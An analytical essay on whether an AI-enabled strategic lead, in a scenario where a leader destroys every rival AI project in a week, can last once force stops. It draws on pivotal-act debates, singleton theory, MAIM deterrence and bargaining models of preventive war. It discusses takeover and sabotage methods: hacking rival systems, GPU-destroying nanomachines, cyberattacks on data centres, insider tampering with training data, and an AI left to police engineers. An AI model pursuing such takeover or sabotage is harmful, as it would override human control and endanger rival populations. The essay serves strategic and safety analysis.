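# Can an AI-based advantage over rivals last without continued coercion?

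## What it would mean to hold an AI advantage without coercion

Writers on AI strategy have long considered the possibility that one state, company or AI system will get so far ahead that it can stop its rivals from competing at all. Most of the debate is about how such a lead might arise and whether anyone should seek it. People who agree on those questions often disagree about whether the lead would outlast the force that secured it.

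The scenario used throughout begins with a leader that has the most capable AI in the world. Over seven days, it breaks into every other advanced AI project, wipes the models and ruins the specialised chips that ran them, while losing nothing itself. On the eighth day, it announces that it will attack no one again. Here, "standing down" means that the leader stops using or threatening force against rivals after gaining the advantage.

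The rivals have lost their machines, but they still have their engineers, the published research, their tax revenue and their armies, and some have nuclear weapons. In year 1, the questions are whether any of them has started again and what the leader does when it finds out, given what it promised. By year 5, a rebuilt project might be about where the leader was on the day of the attack. Whether that matters depends on how far the leader has advanced since then. By year 20, the people who made the promise may have left office, and the AI that gave the leader its initial victory is probably obsolete. Anyone who thinks the lead lasts needs to explain how it survives at all three points, and an explanation that works for year 1 may fail for year 20.

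### Pivotal act, decisive strategic advantage, singleton

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, introduced the term "pivotal act" on the reference site Arbital, in a text now on the forum LessWrong. He defined it as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. He kept the definition narrow because he expected people to stretch it. For example, someone with a grant for AI safety might write about unemployed truck drivers, then argue that unemployment slows growth, that slow growth makes countries hostile, and that hostile countries race to build AI. Such work may have some effect on the far future, but too small an effect to count as a pivotal act.

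He illustrates the difference with a deck of cards in which the aces are superintelligences, machines far more capable than people. Dealing continues until an ace turns up, red for a good outcome or black for a ruinous one. A card that changes the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red is pivotal. A card that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is very welcome but not pivotal, and a card that slows the dealer by 1% hardly counts. By this test, the seven-day attack is not yet a pivotal act. It removes most of the dealers for a while, but whether it changes the colour of the next ace depends on how somebody uses the pause.

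In older texts, "pivotal" also covered catastrophes, so an AI wiping out humanity counted as a pivotal event. Since late 2021, researchers have reserved the word for good events that settle a win or drastically raise its probability, because they had no specific word for winning moves. *Pivotal Acts might Not be What You Think they are* is partly a complaint that people still hear "pivotal act" as a plan to take over the world. Andrew Critch, a critic of such plans, uses the term more loosely in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* to mean a single large act sufficient to move humanity off a dangerous path, with no mention of a billion years.

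The term "decisive strategic advantage" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, quotes Bostrom's definition of it as technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". The term describes a capacity, whether or not its holder uses it. Mateusz distinguishes it from lesser leads, such as the strength to win a war against every rival at heavy cost, or a stronger bargaining position. The leader in the scenario has shown that it can wreck AI projects, but the scenario leaves open whether it could also overcome its rivals' armies and missiles.

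The EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that the advantage is relative to its time, since a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not do so today. It also raises the possibility that domination requires safety from future attacks as well as existing ones. That would settle the question of duration by definition, because a lead that lapsed in year 12 would never have been decisive. It seems better to use the term for the leader's strength at the time and to treat how long that strength lasts as a factual question.

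The third term, singleton, is defined in Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and can effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A world dictatorship would be one example, but so would a democratic world republic, a world where all advanced cultures have come to hold the same basic values, or one where a moral code has spread because its followers favour each other and people benefit from joining them. A singleton therefore need not arise through conquest. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) restates the idea as a regime that has solved the major global problems of coordination and bargaining. It treats the worry that a small group might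 capture the future as a separate matter, so a person can want a singleton and still fear that outcome.

An actor can have any one of these without the other two. For the pivotal act, Yudkowsky imagines an AI that scans fifty human researchers and runs the copies at 10,000 times normal speed. The copies could do a century of thinking in under four days, which might be enough to work out how to build a safe superintelligence, and they wouldn't rule anyone. Arguably, an AI able to build such scanners could do so much else that its owners would hold a decisive advantage whether they wanted it or not. Arbital's *Pivotal act* includes a clearer example, a way to make people significantly smarter than anyone now alive, which a hospital could develop and publish. It also lists preventing all hostile superintelligences, "in the nice case, only temporarily", and counts a unified world government with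 a strong monitoring regime as a borderline case. So a pivotal act doesn't require permanent rule, and apparently doesn't require ruling anyone.

The usual candidate for an unused decisive advantage is the United States when it alone had atomic bombs. In an online reading group on Bostrom's book (KatjaGrace 2014, *Superintelligence 7*), JoshuaFox thought the Americans could have dominated the world by striking Soviet cities at once and quickly building more bombs. Lumifer doubted it because the Soviet Union had just recovered from losing much of its army and most of its manufacturing capacity, and losing a few more cities might only have led it to invade the rest of Europe. If JoshuaFox was right, the United States had a decisive advantage and did not use it, and no singleton followed. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* reports Bostrom's view that much of what restrains human powers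 in such a position, including their reluctance to risk everything on an even chance, would not apply to an artificial system.

A singleton without either of the others is easier to picture. For example, the world's states might form a federal republic by treaty, over decades, and give it the only army. No member would ever have had the power to dominate the rest, and no single act would have created the republic. The republic might also turn out badly, and Bostrom warns that a whole civilisation would then go bad with it.

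### What counts as coercion

Coercion ordinarily means using force or threats to control a person's actions, as distinct from persuading or manipulating them (Kiener, *Coercion*). Philosophers disagree about what is central to it. In Robert Nozick's 1969 account, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, the coercer wants to stop someone from doing something and credibly tells them that doing it will bring a consequence that makes it not worth doing. They hold back, partly for that reason. Three years earlier, J. R. Lucas had written that force is at work whenever someone is prevented, "in spite of all his efforts", from doing what he could otherwise have done by himself. His model case was imprisonment, where the prisoner's opinion of any threat hardly matters. Anderson (2010), in *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, calls Nozick's line of thinking the "pressure"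 approach and proposes an alternative centred, like the older tradition, on enforcement.

Suppose that during its seven days the leader secretly installed software in the world's chip factories to spoil any processor designed for advanced AI. On Nozick's account, the leader coerces nobody in year 5 because it has communicated nothing, but on Lucas's account it is using force every day.

"Continued coercion" can therefore mean several things. To keep them apart, this report uses its own scale, which runs from the most open use of force to no force at all.

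1. Active force: repeated attacks, seizures or sabotage, each ordered as the need arises. The leader discovers a new rival data centre in year 3 and wrecks it.
2. Standing threat: a declared readiness to attack whoever crosses a stated line. The leader publishes a limit on computing power and says what will happen to anyone who exceeds it.
3. Automatic denial: machinery left in place that blocks a given activity without any further decision, like the software in the chip factories.
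4. Reserve power: superiority that the leader neither uses nor threatens to use but that rivals know exists. The leader keeps quiet, and everyone remembers the seven days.
5. Consent: compliance by rivals because they prefer the order to its alternatives, apart from any fear of force.

Standing down excludes active force and the standing threat. It doesn't obviously exclude automatic denial or reserve power, and much of the disagreement about whether a lead can last "without coercion" is about whether those two count as coercion. Thomas Hobbes held that a covenant extorted by fear is valid, so by his account a frightened rival who signs has consented. Under the last clause of the definition of consent used here, that rival has not consented, because it is still responding to a threat or to reserve power.

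Critch's description of a forcible shutdown in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* covers a wide range of methods: hacking into competitors' systems to destroy their data, tiny robots that find and wreck AI hardware, machine-written media campaigns to get rival companies closed by legal means, and demonstrations of power followed by a demand to shut down "or else". The hacking and the robots are active force, though robots that stayed on patrol would amount to automatic denial. The demand is a standing threat for as long as it remains in effect. The media campaign fits the scale badly because it works by manipulation, which Kiener would not call coercion, even if the rival company still ends up closed.

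A police force that rarely makes arrests looks like reserve power, but on this scale it is a standing threat with occasional active force, because the law and its penalties are published. The low number of arrests is poor evidence about what keeps order, since it could mean either that the threat works so well that nobody tests it or that most people would behave decently anyway. The only way to find out would be to dismiss the police. Any peaceful year 5 in the scenario will be hard to interpret for the same reason.

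A locked door is a simple example of automatic denial. It stops burglars whether or not they know of the owner or fear punishment, and it works while the owner sleeps. But somebody has to replace the lock when thieves learn to pick it. In most towns, a person who breaks the door down will also face the police, so what looks like pure denial is often backed by a threat.

The export ban is the hardest of the three to place on the scale. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed in a 2024 essay quoted by Mateusz that a coalition of democracies gain a lead partly by blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and the equipment for making them. Refusing to sell is not force against the buyer, even by Lucas's wide definition, because nobody can buy something alone. If the seller adds that the ban will end once the buyer gives up its AI programme, the offer starts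 to resemble Nozick's communicated threat, though it threatens no attack. The ban does coerce the coalition's own chip makers, who face penalties if they ship the forbidden goods. It is also not automatic, because officials have to keep the list of those goods up to date. Placing a policy on the scale therefore requires first saying who is being coerced, and the scale has no step for economic pressure without force behind it.

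### Buying time and settling the order

How long the advantage has to last depends on what the leader wants it for, and two aims are easy to run together.

The first purpose is to buy years for safety research. Bostrom gives the example of a developer whose AI is fully functional but needs six more months of work before anyone can control it safely. A team with a large lead can stop to do this work without being overtaken by someone less careful, as might happen in a close race. For this purpose, the scenario is a success if rivals are still disabled when the research is finished. Their return in year 6 need not be a failure, but it would be if they came back with unsafe methods and no interest in better ones. Buying time therefore also requires a way to get the results to these rivals or to protect everyone else from them.

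The second aim is to settle the world's order for good. Bostrom also mentions that a leader might try, while its lead lasts, to achieve enough global coordination to prevent the launch of dangerous AI permanently, for instance by forming a singleton. He has suggested that a singleton might be stable forever. Under this aim, a rival's return in year 6 is a serious problem unless the new order can accommodate the rival, and even a quiet year 20 is little evidence that the order will last.

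The same facts can therefore mean that one aim succeeds and the other fails. If rivals recover in year 8, the leader has had sixteen times the half-year that Bostrom's developer needed, but has not come close to permanent rule. If coercion must continue forever, the second aim, permanent rule without it, is impossible, but the first may still be achievable. Showing that a few years are enough would not show that anyone could govern the world without force.

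There are five competing views of what it would take for an AI advantage to last. The first is that the leader must keep using force, because rivals who still have their people and their motives will rebuild as soon as it stops. Defenders of pivotal acts reply that the right act creates a barrier or a changed situation that keeps working after the actor has stopped. The third view is that a single supreme authority could be so secure that it would seldom have to use its force. The fourth is that the leader can leave its rivals alone and outgrow them until whatever they rebuild is too small to matter. The fifth is that a lead lasts when the losing side gets a settlement it would rather keep than overturn.

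## The case that the advantage ends when force stops

On the eighth day, the leader still faces every government whose AI projects it has just wrecked. People who think force has to continue mostly argue from what those governments will do next. Some also point to what the governments had reason to do beforehand, and to how few tools a leader has left once its lead starts to shrink. These practical worries rest on a general theory of why states fight wars that both sides would rather avoid. The theory applies even when nobody is irrational, badly informed or bent on conquest.

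### Rebuilding

In a comment on Critch's 2022 post about "pivotal act" intentions, one reader said they had never understood what a hypothetical AI team was supposed to do after melting the world's GPUs, the chips on which most advanced AI runs. The reader expected every government on Earth to treat the team as an enemy and destroy it, unless it could defend itself militarily. Countries would then rebuild the chip factories and carry on as before, in a more hostile world with more reason to race.

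The reader concluded that the team won't survive unless its AI can defeat every country's armed forces. To keep society from falling apart afterwards, the team also has to become the government, or take over or persuade the existing ones. Any true pivotal act would therefore amount to an AI-powered world government. This would remove much of the appeal of pivotal acts. Their supporters hoped that an AI fit for one drastic task would be easier to make safe than one fit for everything, but an AI that can hold off the world's armies and then run the world would need very broad abilities.

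Some of these premises are much safer than others. The knowledge survives, because the leader destroyed only models and chips. The motive probably grows, since a government that once saw AI as one industry among many has now watched a foreign system break into its networks. How fast that government could act is a factual question, and the argument depends heavily on the answer.

The argument is weaker where it concludes that the leader must become a world government. Bostrom's definition of a singleton includes control over taxes and borders, but a leader could, in principle, stop other countries from making one kind of chip and leave everything else to them. Those countries have armies, though, so the leader would still need military superiority over any that were determined to rebuild. That need is enough to support the view that force must continue.

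Another participant in the discussion conceded that melting the GPUs once would not be pivotal, because the act also has to stop people from building new ones. That participant suggested AI-written propaganda that would not provoke governments, or hardy nanomachines that destroy GPUs and do little else. The first reader considered the propaganda another way to establish world government, and expected people to find ways around the machines' definition of a GPU. Both accepted that something has to keep working after the first strike, but they disagreed about whether it could be anything other than rule by the people who struck.

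### Striking first

Rivals might not wait for the seven days to happen. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a state racing towards sole possession of superintelligence threatens its rivals whether or not it controls the system, because losing control would endanger everyone and keeping it would leave rivals at that state's mercy. Rivals therefore have reason to disable the project early. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

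Hendrycks and colleagues describe escalating methods of acting against a rival's AI project: espionage, covert sabotage (a blackmailed insider might tamper with training data), open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, missile strikes on data centres, and wider hostilities. These are hard to defend against, since burying a large data centre can take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, can push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and does not protect against insiders. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that any rival that finds a project unacceptably dangerous can probably stop it.

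Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach a similar conclusion from the assumptions behind the case for racing. They grant that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and put their own survival first. An adversary watching the project near completion then has to weigh a limited attack, which might stay limited, against the permanent loss of its nuclear deterrent. Secrecy doesn't solve the leader's problem. If spies can get in, the adversary can copy the work and keep pace, and if they can't, it has more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game about such a race in which the runners-up regularly turned to direct military conflict. This is some evidence of how people reason in this position, though the players didn't face the real consequences of war.

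In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, splits the argument into three steps and estimates how likely each is, with the United States as the leader and China as the rival. Delaney gives about a 70% chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, Delaney's estimate is about 60% that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and if both hold, 60% that the Americans would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is then about 25%.

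The third step matters less for the question of continued force than it does for Delaney, because if the United States refused to back down, it would presumably be fighting. The first two steps alone give 42%. These numbers are Delaney's guesses, and Delaney lists serious reasons to doubt each step. China might fear retaliation, expect to catch up quickly by copying, or never see a clear threshold for attacking.

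These arguments all concern attacks made before the leader has its advantage. Katzke and Futerman say that such attacks would "necessarily be preemptive". Applying the argument to year 1 of the scenario is an inference from their work, and it is easier to infer that rivals would still have a motive to attack than that they would still have the means. Rivals in these accounts fear what the leader could do to them, and standing down doesn't change that. If anything, the leader's relative power is greatest when it makes its promise.

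It is less clear whether rivals could act on the motive. Katzke and Futerman reason that if rivals can still deter the holder of superintelligence, its advantage was never decisive. A leader with a decisive advantage therefore has little to fear from reprisals, but the leader in the scenario may not have one. If its rivals still have working missiles, they could bomb its data centres, and the leader would have to keep disarming them or live with the risk. Hendrycks and colleagues allow that a first mover's lead might persist "indefinitely" if AI improved itself fast enough, but they mainly argue that rivals wouldn't let anyone get that far.

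### A shrinking margin

Amodei has written that it is unclear whether a world with a single AI power would last, but that a temporary lead might become durable because AI systems help make smarter AI systems. That possibility depends on a fairly sharp jump in capability between very capable AI and superintelligence. Without such a jump, rivals with slightly worse systems can still compete, and the leader's lead shrinks.

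The leader may want to use its remaining time to set rules for everyone's AI. Leading states have usually got their way partly through trade, alliances and institutions that others regard as legitimate, which take a long time to build. A sudden AI lead may damage all three. Allies become vulnerable to a system they can't influence, and the export bans and secrecy that protect the lead also cut off the trade that gave the leader influence. The leader may then remain clearly superior only in armed force.

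Katzke and Futerman quote Amodei's phrase "eternal 1991" for the position he hopes the democracies can reach, but the years after 1991 don't fully support either side. The United States was then about as far ahead of its competitors as it has ever been, yet it could not stop India and Pakistan from testing nuclear weapons in 1998. Still, it kept its lead for years without attacking any of its main competitors. A leader that only wants to stay ahead could accept that outcome, but one that has to prevent everyone else from building a certain kind of machine could not. That leader would also know that using force is easier this year than it will be in five years, once its rivals have recovered.

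### Why a promise of peace can fail

Two political scientists have worked out that last point in detail. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why rational states fight at all, since war destroys things and there should always be some settlement that both sides prefer. If one state has an 80% chance of beating another, for instance, dividing what they are fighting over roughly 80 to 20 gives each about what it could expect from a war, without the damage. Fearon finds two main reasons they might still fight, which are that they may have reason to lie about their strength or resolve, and that they may be unable to commit themselves to a deal.

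In Fearon's account of preventive war, one state is rising and another declining. The rising state can promise not to exploit its future strength, but once it is strong, it will have good reason to ask for more, and no higher authority can hold it to its word. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, published by Political Violence at a Glance, says that both sides would prefer such a promise to fighting, but both know it will be worthless. So the declining state may attack while it still can. Fearon stresses that it may do this even if it doesn't expect an invasion, because it fears the peace it will have to accept later.

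*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies this to the period before anyone has superintelligence, when the leading project is the rising power and its rivals are declining. After the seven days, the roles are reversed. The rival starts from almost nothing and gains strength as it rebuilds, while the leader has the most to lose by waiting. Even if the leader's announcement was sincere, it may not hold, because the rival can't credibly promise that a rebuilt project will never use its new strength to demand a larger share.

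This problem is harder than the one Katzke and Futerman describe. They think the race to superintelligence is a "trust dilemma". In their illustration, each of two states gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each would rather hold back if it is confident that the other will, so inspections that provide that confidence could be enough to prevent a race. In Fearon's model, the two sides may go to war even though they understand each other's motives perfectly.

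Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a general model of this mechanism. Two parties divide a stream of benefits each year and can't commit to future divisions. Either can use force to lock in an expected share, but doing so destroys some of the benefits. If their relative power is about to shift, the side that is weak for now has to offer the strong one enough to keep it from using force. It can offer only this year's benefits and whatever it won't be able to take back once it is stronger.

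The condition under which the leader resumes force follows in a few lines. Let control over the world's AI be worth 1 per year, and let δ, the discount factor, be what a benefit next year is worth compared with the same benefit now. Then the whole future stream is worth 1/(1 − δ). The rival's chance of winning a war is p1 today and p2 after it recovers next year. A war costs the leader cL and the rival cR, once, and the winner keeps the prize forever. If the leader attacks now, it can expect

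(1 − p1)/(1 − δ) − cL.

If it waits, it keeps everything this year. From next year, the rival could get p2/(1 − δ) − cR by fighting, so it won't accept less. Assume that the leader makes the offers and gives the rival exactly that. The leader can then expect

1 + δ[(1 − p2)/(1 − δ) + cR].

The rival's own cost of war helps the leader here, because a rival for whom fighting is expensive settles for less. The leader prefers to attack when the first amount is larger than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) and cancelling gives

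δ·p2 − p1 > (1 − δ)(cL + δ·cR).

The left side of the inequality is how much the rival's prospects improve. The right side is how much both parties save per year by staying at peace. Powell's general condition for a breakdown is that the shift in power is larger than the surplus peace would preserve. If war has fixed costs like these, that condition reduces to the same inequality.

If one year's control is worth 1 and the discount factor δ is 0.95, permanent control is worth 20. Suppose the rival has a 5% chance of winning a war today, and that fighting would set it back by the equivalent of one year's control, win or lose.

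| Rival's chance after recovery | Leader's cost of war | Left side | Right side | Value of attacking | Value of peace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1 | 0.33 | 0.0975 | 18 | 13.35 | Force resumes |
| 10% | 1 | 0.045 | 0.0975 | 18 | 19.05 | Peace holds |
| 40% | 10 | 0.33 | 0.5475 | 9 | 13.35 | Peace holds |

In the first case, a recovered rival could get 7 by fighting (40% of 20, minus the 1 it would lose by fighting), so the leader would have to give up 35% of the prize every year from then on. The leader does better by attacking again. In the second case, the rival recovers only to a 10% chance of winning and can demand just 5% of the prize, which is too little for the leader to fight over. In the third case, the rival is as strong as in the first, but the leader would lose ten years' worth of the prize by fighting, so it settles.

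The two peaceful results depend on who makes the offers. In Fearon's own version, the rising side makes the demands and leaves the other with no more than it could get by fighting. The condition then becomes δ·p2 − p1 > cL(1 − δ)². The right side shrinks to 0.0025 in the first two cases and 0.025 in the third, and all three end in force. It's hard to imagine a rival with a 10% chance of winning a war dictating terms, so the milder version seems more realistic there. A rival with a 40% chance might be able to, so the peace in the third case is less secure than it looks in the table.

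### When force is cheap

With the same numbers and a war cost of 10, the leader tolerates a rival until the rival's chance of winning reaches about 63%. That limit falls to about 16% if the cost is 1, and to about 10% if force is free. AI like that in the scenario pushes the cost towards zero, since the leader disabled every rival project in a week and lost nothing. Everyone knows the leader could do the same again in year 1. A promise to stand down is therefore hardest to believe from a leader who won easily.

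Delaney distinguishes between a decisive advantage and an "overwhelming" one. A country with a decisive advantage has a negligible chance of failing against any adversary but might still suffer heavy losses, while one with an overwhelming advantage would succeed with negligible losses. A leader whose advantage is only decisive has reasons to leave its rival alone. A confrontation would divert resources from its own growth and end profitable trade, and the leader might lose cities if some of the rival's missiles survived. The threat from those missiles helps to make the leader's promise to leave its rival alone believable, so a leader that sincerely wants to stand down has some reason not to destroy them.

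Delaney finds it hard to imagine how the United States could bind itself to restraint before gaining the advantage, because the usual international pressures would no longer work afterward. One possible exception is building the AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, though the United States might not want to restrict itself that much.

Assuming that war has a fixed cost may also understate how tempting force is. Powell points out that if the parties are patient enough, a one-off cost becomes trivial compared with the whole future, and therefore also considers wars that destroy a fraction of everything at stake. For very patient parties, a rise in the rival's chance of winning from 5% to 40% then leads to war unless the fighting would destroy more than about a quarter of the prize. An attack that ruins the rival's chips and spares almost everything else would destroy much less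 than that.

Powell adds another reason to fight, which doesn't depend on power shifting. Guarding against a threat forever may cost more than trying to eliminate it, because a leader that stands down still has to watch its rivals and stay ahead of them. In the example, a guard that costs a tenth of the prize each year costs 2 in total. One more war also costs 2, counting 1 for the fighting and 1 for the 5% risk of losing a stream worth 20. If guarding cost more than that, the leader would rather eliminate its rivals, provided that a war would do so. AI might make guarding cheap too, which would make this argument much weaker.

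If the leader could use force with little loss, that could also keep the peace by discouraging rivals from rebuilding. In the model, recovery happens automatically, but a government has to decide to build a chip factory. Fearon notes that a rising state may limit its own strength to avoid an attack, and that great powers that gained territory sometimes let others make compensating gains for the same reason. A rival might leave its factories idle where the leader can inspect them, and the lead would last without any attacks or threats. But the rival would be holding back because it expects the leader to use force otherwise, so this peace depends on reserve power. Anyone who counts reserve power as coercion would conclude that the lead still depends on coercion.

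### Where the model may mislead

The assumption that force settles the matter permanently doesn't fit the scenario well. In *The Armed Peace*, Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that the standard theory doesn't explain how fighting solves the commitment problem, and they model war as a sequence of battles with chances to settle along the way. In the scenario, the leader has already fought and won, yet the commitment problem has returned. A second week of attacks would destroy the rival's new chips but leave it with the same engineers, so unless the leader conquers the rival, each attack only delays its recovery.

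How long each attack delays the rival's recovery can change the answer. Suppose the delay is a fixed number of years, each attack has the same cost of 1 and the same 5% risk of losing everything, and the rival's terms for peace are the same as in the first case. If each attack delays recovery by ten years, a leader that strikes whenever the rival is about to recover can expect 15.36, compared with 13.35 from peace. If the delay is only five years, the leader can expect 12.45 from attacking and should settle. The break-even point is about six years. If the rival rebuilds fast enough, then, a leader that cares only about its share would do better to make a deal than to keep attacking, even though people who argue that force must continue usually cite fast rebuilding in support.

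Recovery will also take longer than the single step in the model, but a gradual recovery can still lead to war, even though Powell traces these wars to shifts in power that are both large and rapid. In the first case, if one war settles things, the leader is still better off attacking at the start when the same rise is spread evenly over ten years. It would get 18 from war and about 15.8 from peace, and the recovery would have to take roughly 25 years before peace was the better choice. The leader already has the entire prize, so the rival has nothing to offer in advance to make up for the leader's later losses. What counts as rapid depends on the leader's patience, and a government that thinks only as far as the next election might well allow a ten-year recovery.

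The result is different if the rival's strength comes from the leader's concessions. Powell describes a later model by Fearon in which two states bargain over territory that makes whoever holds it stronger. They never fight as long as each small concession shifts the odds of winning only slightly. A leader that licensed chips to its rival in small batches would be in a similar position, because it could control the pace. The risk of war returns if a single concession, such as a mountain pass, causes a sudden jump in the odds. With AI, the equivalent might be the amount of computing power at which a system starts to improve itself. Powell calculates that if war would destroy a tenth of everything at stake, the jump has to be at least 11 percentage points to guarantee fighting.

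The model's leader also cares only about its share. A leader that attacked because it feared a badly designed superintelligence would not be much reassured by keeping 65% of the prize while its rival went on building one. It might attack even if the rival asked for nothing. In this respect, a leader that cared about the whole world could be quicker to use force than a selfish one. A leader that only wanted time for safety research could let the rival return once the rival had adopted the results.

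Moral reluctance, or voters who don't want a war, would have the same effect as a higher cost of fighting. The nuclear age offers some evidence of this. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Both rivals were gaining strength, but the United States attacked neither. The reason may have been conscience, fear of the cost, or doubt that an attack would work, but a temporary advantage over a rising rival has not always led to an attack.

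Governments also contain factions with their own interests. Powell shows that if winning a war would help the faction in power stay there, two states can fight even though each would prefer peace if it acted as a single unit. That faction prefers a larger share of a smaller total. The leader's government in year 20 may have that motive.

Everyone in the model can also see how strong the rival is, but a real rival would probably rebuild in secret. Fearon recounts that before the war of 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at about even if it attacked at once. Japan couldn't correct the Russians without revealing how it planned to win. A rival with a rebuilt AI project would also have to choose whether to reveal its strength, which might win concessions or bring another seven days of attacks. The leader would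 have to guess whether the rival had rebuilt, and might strike a project that didn't exist or discover a real one too late.

The historical record gives the theory only moderate support. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, but he is more cautious about 1914. German leaders feared Russia's growing strength, but at the start of the July crisis they seem to have hoped that Russia would give way. Fearon concludes that the preventive motive made them much more willing to risk a war that also had other causes.

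## Pivotal acts designed to keep working after the actor stops

Most defenders of pivotal acts accept that a leader who only destroyed rivals' machines would soon face new ones, but they reply that an act rivals can undo isn't pivotal. The point came up in 2021, in the discussion under a long exchange between Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo. Someone suggested destroying every chip factory on Earth, which wouldn't require an advanced AI. A participant answered that this would be big but not pivotal, because a generation later people would have rebuilt the factories, or improved their programs enough to create a dangerous AI on old chips, and the world wouldn't obviously be better off.

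Whether that answer is right depends on what the time is for. Another comment in the discussion was that anyone who expected AI to kill everyone within six months to two years should count a ten-year delay as pivotal, because it would give researchers five to twenty times as long to make AI safe. This seems correct for a leader who wants to buy time, but a leader who wants to settle the world's order would have failed if the same race resumed after ten quiet years.

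The stricter usage keeps the word "pivotal" precise by reserving it for acts that rivals can't undo. Pivotal acts then last by definition, but it remains an open question whether anyone can carry one out. A participant in a later discussion suggested that people may be unable to tell in advance whether an act would be pivotal. The leader in the scenario has this problem on the eighth day, when it promises to stand down without knowing whether what it has done will last.

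### A barrier with a lock

In Yudkowsky's own example, machines destroy the world's GPU farms, the large installations where companies train AI, and then stay in place to stop anyone from building a new system with more than one networked GPU. He wrote that this would suspend work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, "indefinitely pending an unlock". The objection that rivals could rebuild fails here because the machines remain to stop them.

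He also calls the example unrealistic. Every act he thinks would work is far outside what people will discuss in politics, so he picked one he could truthfully say he doesn't want to carry out. He objects to it because operating machines all over the planet would be much harder to make safe than the easiest pivotal act he can see. In *AGI Ruin*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, he describes burning all GPUs as a "mild overestimate" of the power needed to stop somebody else from destroying the world. In the exchange with Ngo, he said he had a more manageable act in mind but didn't describe it.

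Criticizing the example's engineering as if it were a plan would therefore be a mistake. The example is still worth testing as an answer to the rebuilding objection, because it is the clearest published case of a barrier meant to outlast the attack.

The question of who can lift the barrier, and when, has had less attention than the machines, but it matters more for whether the actor has really stopped. Presumably, somebody lifts the barrier once researchers know how to build a safe superintelligence. Whoever can lift it decides when AI development resumes, and perhaps for whom. A government that wanted its AI industry back would have good reason to court, bribe or kidnap whoever held that power, and by year 20 that power may belong to people who never shared the original purpose. The actor could give up any means of lifting the barrier, but then the barrier would remain after the danger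 had passed, and nobody could correct a mistake in its design.

### Continued coercion or a changed environment

On the five-step scale, destroying the existing farms counts as active force, and the machinery left behind counts as automatic denial. It is debatable whether the actor has then stood down.

In year 5, nobody is giving orders, making demands or watching a particular country. The people who set up the barrier could all be dead. An engineer might come to plan around the limit much as she would a shortage of some metal, and she would otherwise live under the same government and laws as before. Nozick's account of coercion requires somebody to communicate a threat, so it is hard to find a coercer on that account. A defender of the act can say that the actor changed the world once and then left it alone.

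But the machines destroy people's property whenever they cross a line that somebody chose. That fits Lucas's account of force exactly, because the builder fails despite her efforts. A minefield seems a closer comparison than a metal shortage. If a farmer steps on a mine ten years after the army that laid it went home, few people would say the army had stopped using force. Once people know about the machines, most won't try to build a farm, because they expect to lose it. The machines deter them as a standing threat would, even though nobody has announced one.

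The barrier seems to count as coercion because someone can unlock it. No one can end a real shortage of metal just by deciding to, but anyone who can lift the barrier is choosing to leave it up, and the people it holds back can reasonably blame them for that. If the actor had destroyed the key, the machinery would still be doing harm that somebody intended, but no one could stop it.

How long the advantage lasts depends less on what the barrier is called than on whether it needs anyone's attention. A minefield, like a mountain range, keeps people out without further orders, but it stops working once people learn to clear it.

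### Designing around the barrier

The machinery has to tell forbidden hardware from permitted hardware, and chip designers can study what it destroys. One participant in the 2021 discussion expected them to work out which features it detected and then design an AI chip that passed as an ordinary one. There were also doubts about how the machinery would recognise a computer at all, and what it would do about a program spread across thousands of ordinary machines. The actor could widen the ban, up to destroying every computer, which would stop AI development indefinitely. But a longer delay would cause more disruption, because supply chains and much of the rest of the economy run on the same hardware.

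The reply was that the actor might have to make further moves, but that anyone who could set up such a barrier would be able to make them. This is plausible as a claim about power, but it no longer supports the claim that the actor can stop. An actor who updates the barrier each time designers find a way through is using active force, because they are deciding case by case what to destroy next.

The actor could instead leave an AI behind to make those moves. The denial would still be automatic in the sense that no person would decide anything, but an AI that studies the world's engineers, anticipates their workarounds and picks new targets is much more like a permanent police force than a lock. The actor would need it to stay obedient for as long as the barrier stood, and in year 20 someone would still have to maintain the properties that keep it safe. MIRI compares a running AI of this kind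 to the core of a nuclear reactor, which avoids meltdown only because people actively maintain such properties.

Designers might not need any tricks, because ordinary processors can also train AI, though far less efficiently. In a separate discussion, one participant argued that destroying GPUs would only stall development, because processors and programs keep improving. Someone replied that GPUs are about twenty times better for this work, and used an estimate that the cost of training a system of given ability was halving every 16 months. At that rate, making up a factor of twenty takes a little over four halvings, or just under six years. In the scenario, rivals using only ordinary processors would then get back to the leader's starting point soon after year 5.

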